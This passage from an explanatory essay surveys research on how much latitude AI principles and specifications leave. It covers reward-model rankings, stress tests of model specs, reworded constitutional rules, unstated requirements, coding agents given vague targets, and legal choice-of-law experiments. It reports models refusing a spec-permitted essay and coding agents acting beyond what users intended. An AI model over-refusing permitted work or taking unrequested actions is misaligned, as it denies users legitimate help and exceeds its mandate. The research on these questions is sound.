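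Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score. If two responses score r₁ and r₀, the usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₀)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behavior.

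Preference data record which response an annotator chose, but not why. An annotator who preferred "See a doctor" to "Take an aspirin" may have put caution ahead of helpfulness or may have doubted that aspirin would work.

### When principles agree, conflict or are indifferent

To find out when annotators need discretion, Buyl and colleagues asked which of two responses each principle in a list favors. The principles are in consensus if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They conflict if two of them favor different responses, and they are indifferent if none favors either.

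On this scheme, an annotator has no discretion under consensus, needs meaningful discretion under conflict, and is unconstrained under indifference. Dworkin could accept most of this, since indifference resembles his strong discretion. But he would deny that conflicting principles leave the annotator free. The principles in *Riggs* also conflicted, and he thought their weights still required a decision against the murderer.

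The study used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public views on how chatbots should behave. The principles include being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response, if either, each principle favored in 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both datasets also contain people's choices. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or favored neither response.

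In the study, discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which an annotator with a preference chose against the principles. Where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often an annotator sided with each principle against each of the others, then ranked the principles by priority using a method like the one used for chess ratings. Discretion discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 20 percent means that two annotators rank about 42 pairs in opposite orders.

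| Annotator | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy from people, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy from people, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a reward model | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
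| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as people did, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. Llama-3 8B's discrepancy on hh-rlhf rose from 69.0 percent before this training to 71.2 percent after it. GPT-4o's tiny arbitrariness means little, because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favored, so its choices were largely being compared with its own judgments. Newer models have superseded all the language models in the table, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

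"Arbitrariness" is also a harsh word for what the study measured in people. The annotators were not working from the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful, so those who chose against the consensus were not disobeying anyone. A consensus can also consist of one principle that favors a response and twenty that are indifferent. The 28.9 percent measures how often people disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of the principles, not how often they abused their discretion.

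People's ranking of the principles also depended on the question they were asked. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, they separately judged which response was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking based on their helpfulness judgments differed from their general ranking by 25.6 percent, and the one based on their safety judgments differed by 32.1 percent. So a slightly different question produced a human ranking about as far from the general one as GPT-4o's was.

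### Yes-or-no categories and graded totals

The scheme combines the binary and graded accounts. Each pair of responses falls into one of three categories, and a consensus either exists or doesn't. The amount of discretion is a rate, such as the share of pairs in which the principles conflict. A list whose principles conflict in 20 pairs out of 100 leaves annotators more discretion than one whose principles conflict in 15. As with the files in Maya's folder, measuring discretion as a rate doesn't imply that any single standard binds only partly.

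The categories leave out differences that matter to a graded account of tightness. If twenty principles favor one response and one favors the other, the pair counts as a conflict, as would a split of eleven to ten. The rate also depends on the list of principles and the dataset. More precise wording can replace one kind of latitude with another. Buyl and colleagues point out that making principles more specific may reduce conflict but increase indifference, while adding principles may reduce indifference but will probably create more conflict.

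In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) discusses the three cases conceptually, without repeating the measurements, and argues that fixed pairs of responses hide many of the choices a model makes when it writes its own. The model may ask a question, refuse, or offer a limited alternative, and a test that only has it choose between two finished responses can't show how often it does each.

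### Disagreement over a model specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI write their own responses to more than 300,000 generated requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. Another model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

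This disagreement can't show how much latitude any one specification leaves, because the four companies trained their models to different standards. A second test compared five models, all from OpenAI. A majority vote of Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 decided whether each response complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five responses passed on 76.1 percent of randomly chosen requests, but on only 17.9 percent of those where the five models strongly disagreed. All five failed on 0.7 percent of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7 percent of those with the most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong disagreement often indicates a contradiction or ambiguity in the specification.

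On 17.9 percent of the requests, the judges accepted all five responses even though they differed widely, which makes these requests the study's best evidence about what the specification permits. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The researchers see this difference as a sign that the specification lacks detail, but a developer might be content to leave such a choice open. On the other 82.1 percent, at least one response failed, so the disagreement includes errors.

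Agreement among models doesn't show that a response is permitted either. The specification told the OpenAI models to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, but all of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges flagged every response.

The judges often disagreed with one another too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of responses. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disagreement concerned a science curriculum for homeschooled children that omitted evolution and climate change. The o3 model passed it after finding nothing false in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because of the omissions. Both had to use judgment to apply the same standard, which is discretion in Dworkin's first weak sense.

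A single judge can also be inconsistent. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models judged whether the same conduct broke a rule, first with the rule alone and then with the full set of rules. When the verdict changed, it was almost always more lenient with the full set. This happened with some of OpenAI's top-level rules, including one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. Some of these changes may be correct, because one rule can create an exception to another, but that explanation is less plausible for top-level rules.

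### Rewording a rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, changed the wording of rules directly. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

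A program then searched for better versions of five ambiguous rules. One model judged 5,000 conversations under each version, using twelve methods of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. The average entropy of the twelve verdicts measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that responses must "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, about what would result if one of the twelve verdicts differed from the others in every conversation. Reworded to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the rule scored 0.033, equivalent to one differing verdict in about 8 percent of conversations.

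Less disagreement doesn't always mean less latitude. One of the original rules required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and scored 0.265. The new version says that a response must not "promote or condone" them, and scored 0.027. A recipe for bread doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule, while a relaxed reader would say the rule isn't relevant. Both can see that the recipe complies with the new version. The rewording probably made more responses clearly permissible, which may be why the verdicts converged. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that requiring opposition differs from forbidding support.

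Telling the five models how to interpret a rule, without changing the rule itself, usually reduced disagreement, but the effect depended on the rule. Many methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

The before-and-after scores show that a small edit can remove nearly all the disagreement at once, but not whether a series of smaller edits would have reduced it steadily.

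*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compares the effects of rephrasing instructions and adding content to them. Models sorted requirements from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, by whether an automatic checker could decide if an AI agent had met them. When the researchers rephrased the sorting instructions, the models disagreed with each other about as often as before, although individual models were inconsistent, changing between 6.6 and 16.3 percent of their own answers. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples cut the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points for the AI Act and 19.6 for FINRA.

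But the results depended heavily on which examples were used. Eight different, equally correct examples settled a partly different set of cases, and accuracy with them was 75.9 percent, compared with 57.7 percent with the first set. The extra detail made the models agree more with each other but did not reliably make them more accurate.

### Requirements that nobody states

A model may follow a standard that nobody has stated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only 10 of its task's requirements. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

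Models met a requirement less often when it was left out of the instructions, by 22.6 percentage points on average and by up to 93.1 points. Yet in 41.1 percent of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They reached that level in 70.7 percent of cases for format requirements, but in 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning a traveler when the weather is bad.

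The results for unstated requirements were also less stable. Their standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When a developer updated a model, a drop of more than 20 points was nearly twice as common for unstated requirements. This is evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle what the models were permitted to do. If a prompt for a travel adviser doesn't mention visas, a model that leaves them out might be using its discretion or breaking an implied norm. The study measures how often the model mentions visas, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

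Models became gradually less reliable at meeting each requirement as prompts stated more of them. They met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when the prompt stated it alone. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7 percent. That is still about 16 and 15 requirements respectively, so the longer prompt got the developer more of what they wanted overall. Each added requirement can narrow the range of permitted responses while making the model more likely to give one outside it.

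Without a control group, researchers can easily attribute agreement to a text that didn't cause it. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), two models separately wrote code for 75 small programming units with no specification, a partial one or a full one. With no specification, they agreed about 83 percent of the time because they shared the industry's usual defaults. The full specification raised the share of code that ran by 25 to 28 percentage points but had almost no effect on agreement. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long agent tasks, addresses a similar problem by scoring each removable detail on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it.

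### Agents with vaguer and vaguer targets

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, provide the best test of whether behavior changes steadily or in jumps, because they used several levels of vagueness. They wrote 69 tasks in managing software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, and worded each one 32 ways while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the intended action (four levels), how clearly they identified the target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The clearest instructions named a unique target, while vaguer ones might say "the old one" when several objects fit.

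The table shows how often each agent acted at all. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are programs that let a model run commands.

| Program and model | Unique target | Slightly vague | Vaguer | Vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 64.7% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.7% | 43.8% | 44.8% | 38.6% |
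| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.3% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 36.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 51.7% | 51.9% | 45.1% | 43.7% |

The wording hardly affected DeepSeek-v4's behavior. Haiku 4.5's rate of acting declined fairly steadily at each step in Claude Code, but in OpenCode it fell by 20 points at the first step and changed much less after that. Both programs used the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the pattern. The pattern also depends on how the researchers spaced the levels, since the steps may not all remove the same amount of information.

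When agents did act, vaguer targets made them much less accurate. The share of these runs in which they did exactly what the user intended and nothing more fell from 67.9 percent with a unique target to 8.6 percent with the vaguest one. It fell less, from 50.9 to 29.4 percent, as the intended action became less clear. The share was almost the same regardless of how much damage was possible, at 42.4 percent for contained tasks and 43.0 percent for those where a mistake could spread.

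These scores compare the agent's action with one intended action, which the vaguest instructions no longer identify. The low figure therefore shows how often agents guessed the intended action, not how many actions the instruction permitted. Agents could also ask a question instead of acting. Haiku 4.5 did so in 38.3 percent of runs in OpenCode and 44.5 percent in Claude Code, but DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7 percent. The scoring doesn't count a question as a safe success, even where asking was the best thing to do.

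Some instructions are vague about how far an agent should go. *AM-Bench* (2026) includes instructions that don't make clear whether the agent should prepare, preview, recommend or submit something. It tests these separately from instructions that leave out information, which could show whether agents treat an unclear goal as permission to finish the job.

### A rule, a standard and 200 identical verdicts

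In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared a precise rule with an open-ended standard, using an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. A driver has injured his passenger, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her damages of $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, which has a rule requiring the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, which has a standard requiring the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both people lived as the correct choice under this standard.

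The judges gave the designated answer 52 percent of the time. They did so more often under the rule than under the standard, though the simple comparison was not statistically significant. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave it in all 200 runs, 100 under the rule and 100 under the standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed the rule more often than the standard.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, so it may have left GPT-5 more latitude than the rule did. The standard requires courts to consider where the injury and the conduct took place as well as where the parties lived, and the materials allow a court to depart from the law of the parties' shared home state for various reasons. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been there. If the standard permits that choice, he used his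 discretion and made no error.

An older model, GPT-4.1, gave the designated answer every time under the standard and never under the rule, perhaps because it always defaulted to the law of the parties' home state. If so, the standard may have had nothing to do with its perfect score. GPT-5 changed its answer when the rule required it to, so it was probably following the legal materials. But its 100 identical verdicts under the South Dakota standard don't show that the standard required them. If Posner and Saran are right, GPT-5 could properly have applied either state's law in at least some of those runs.
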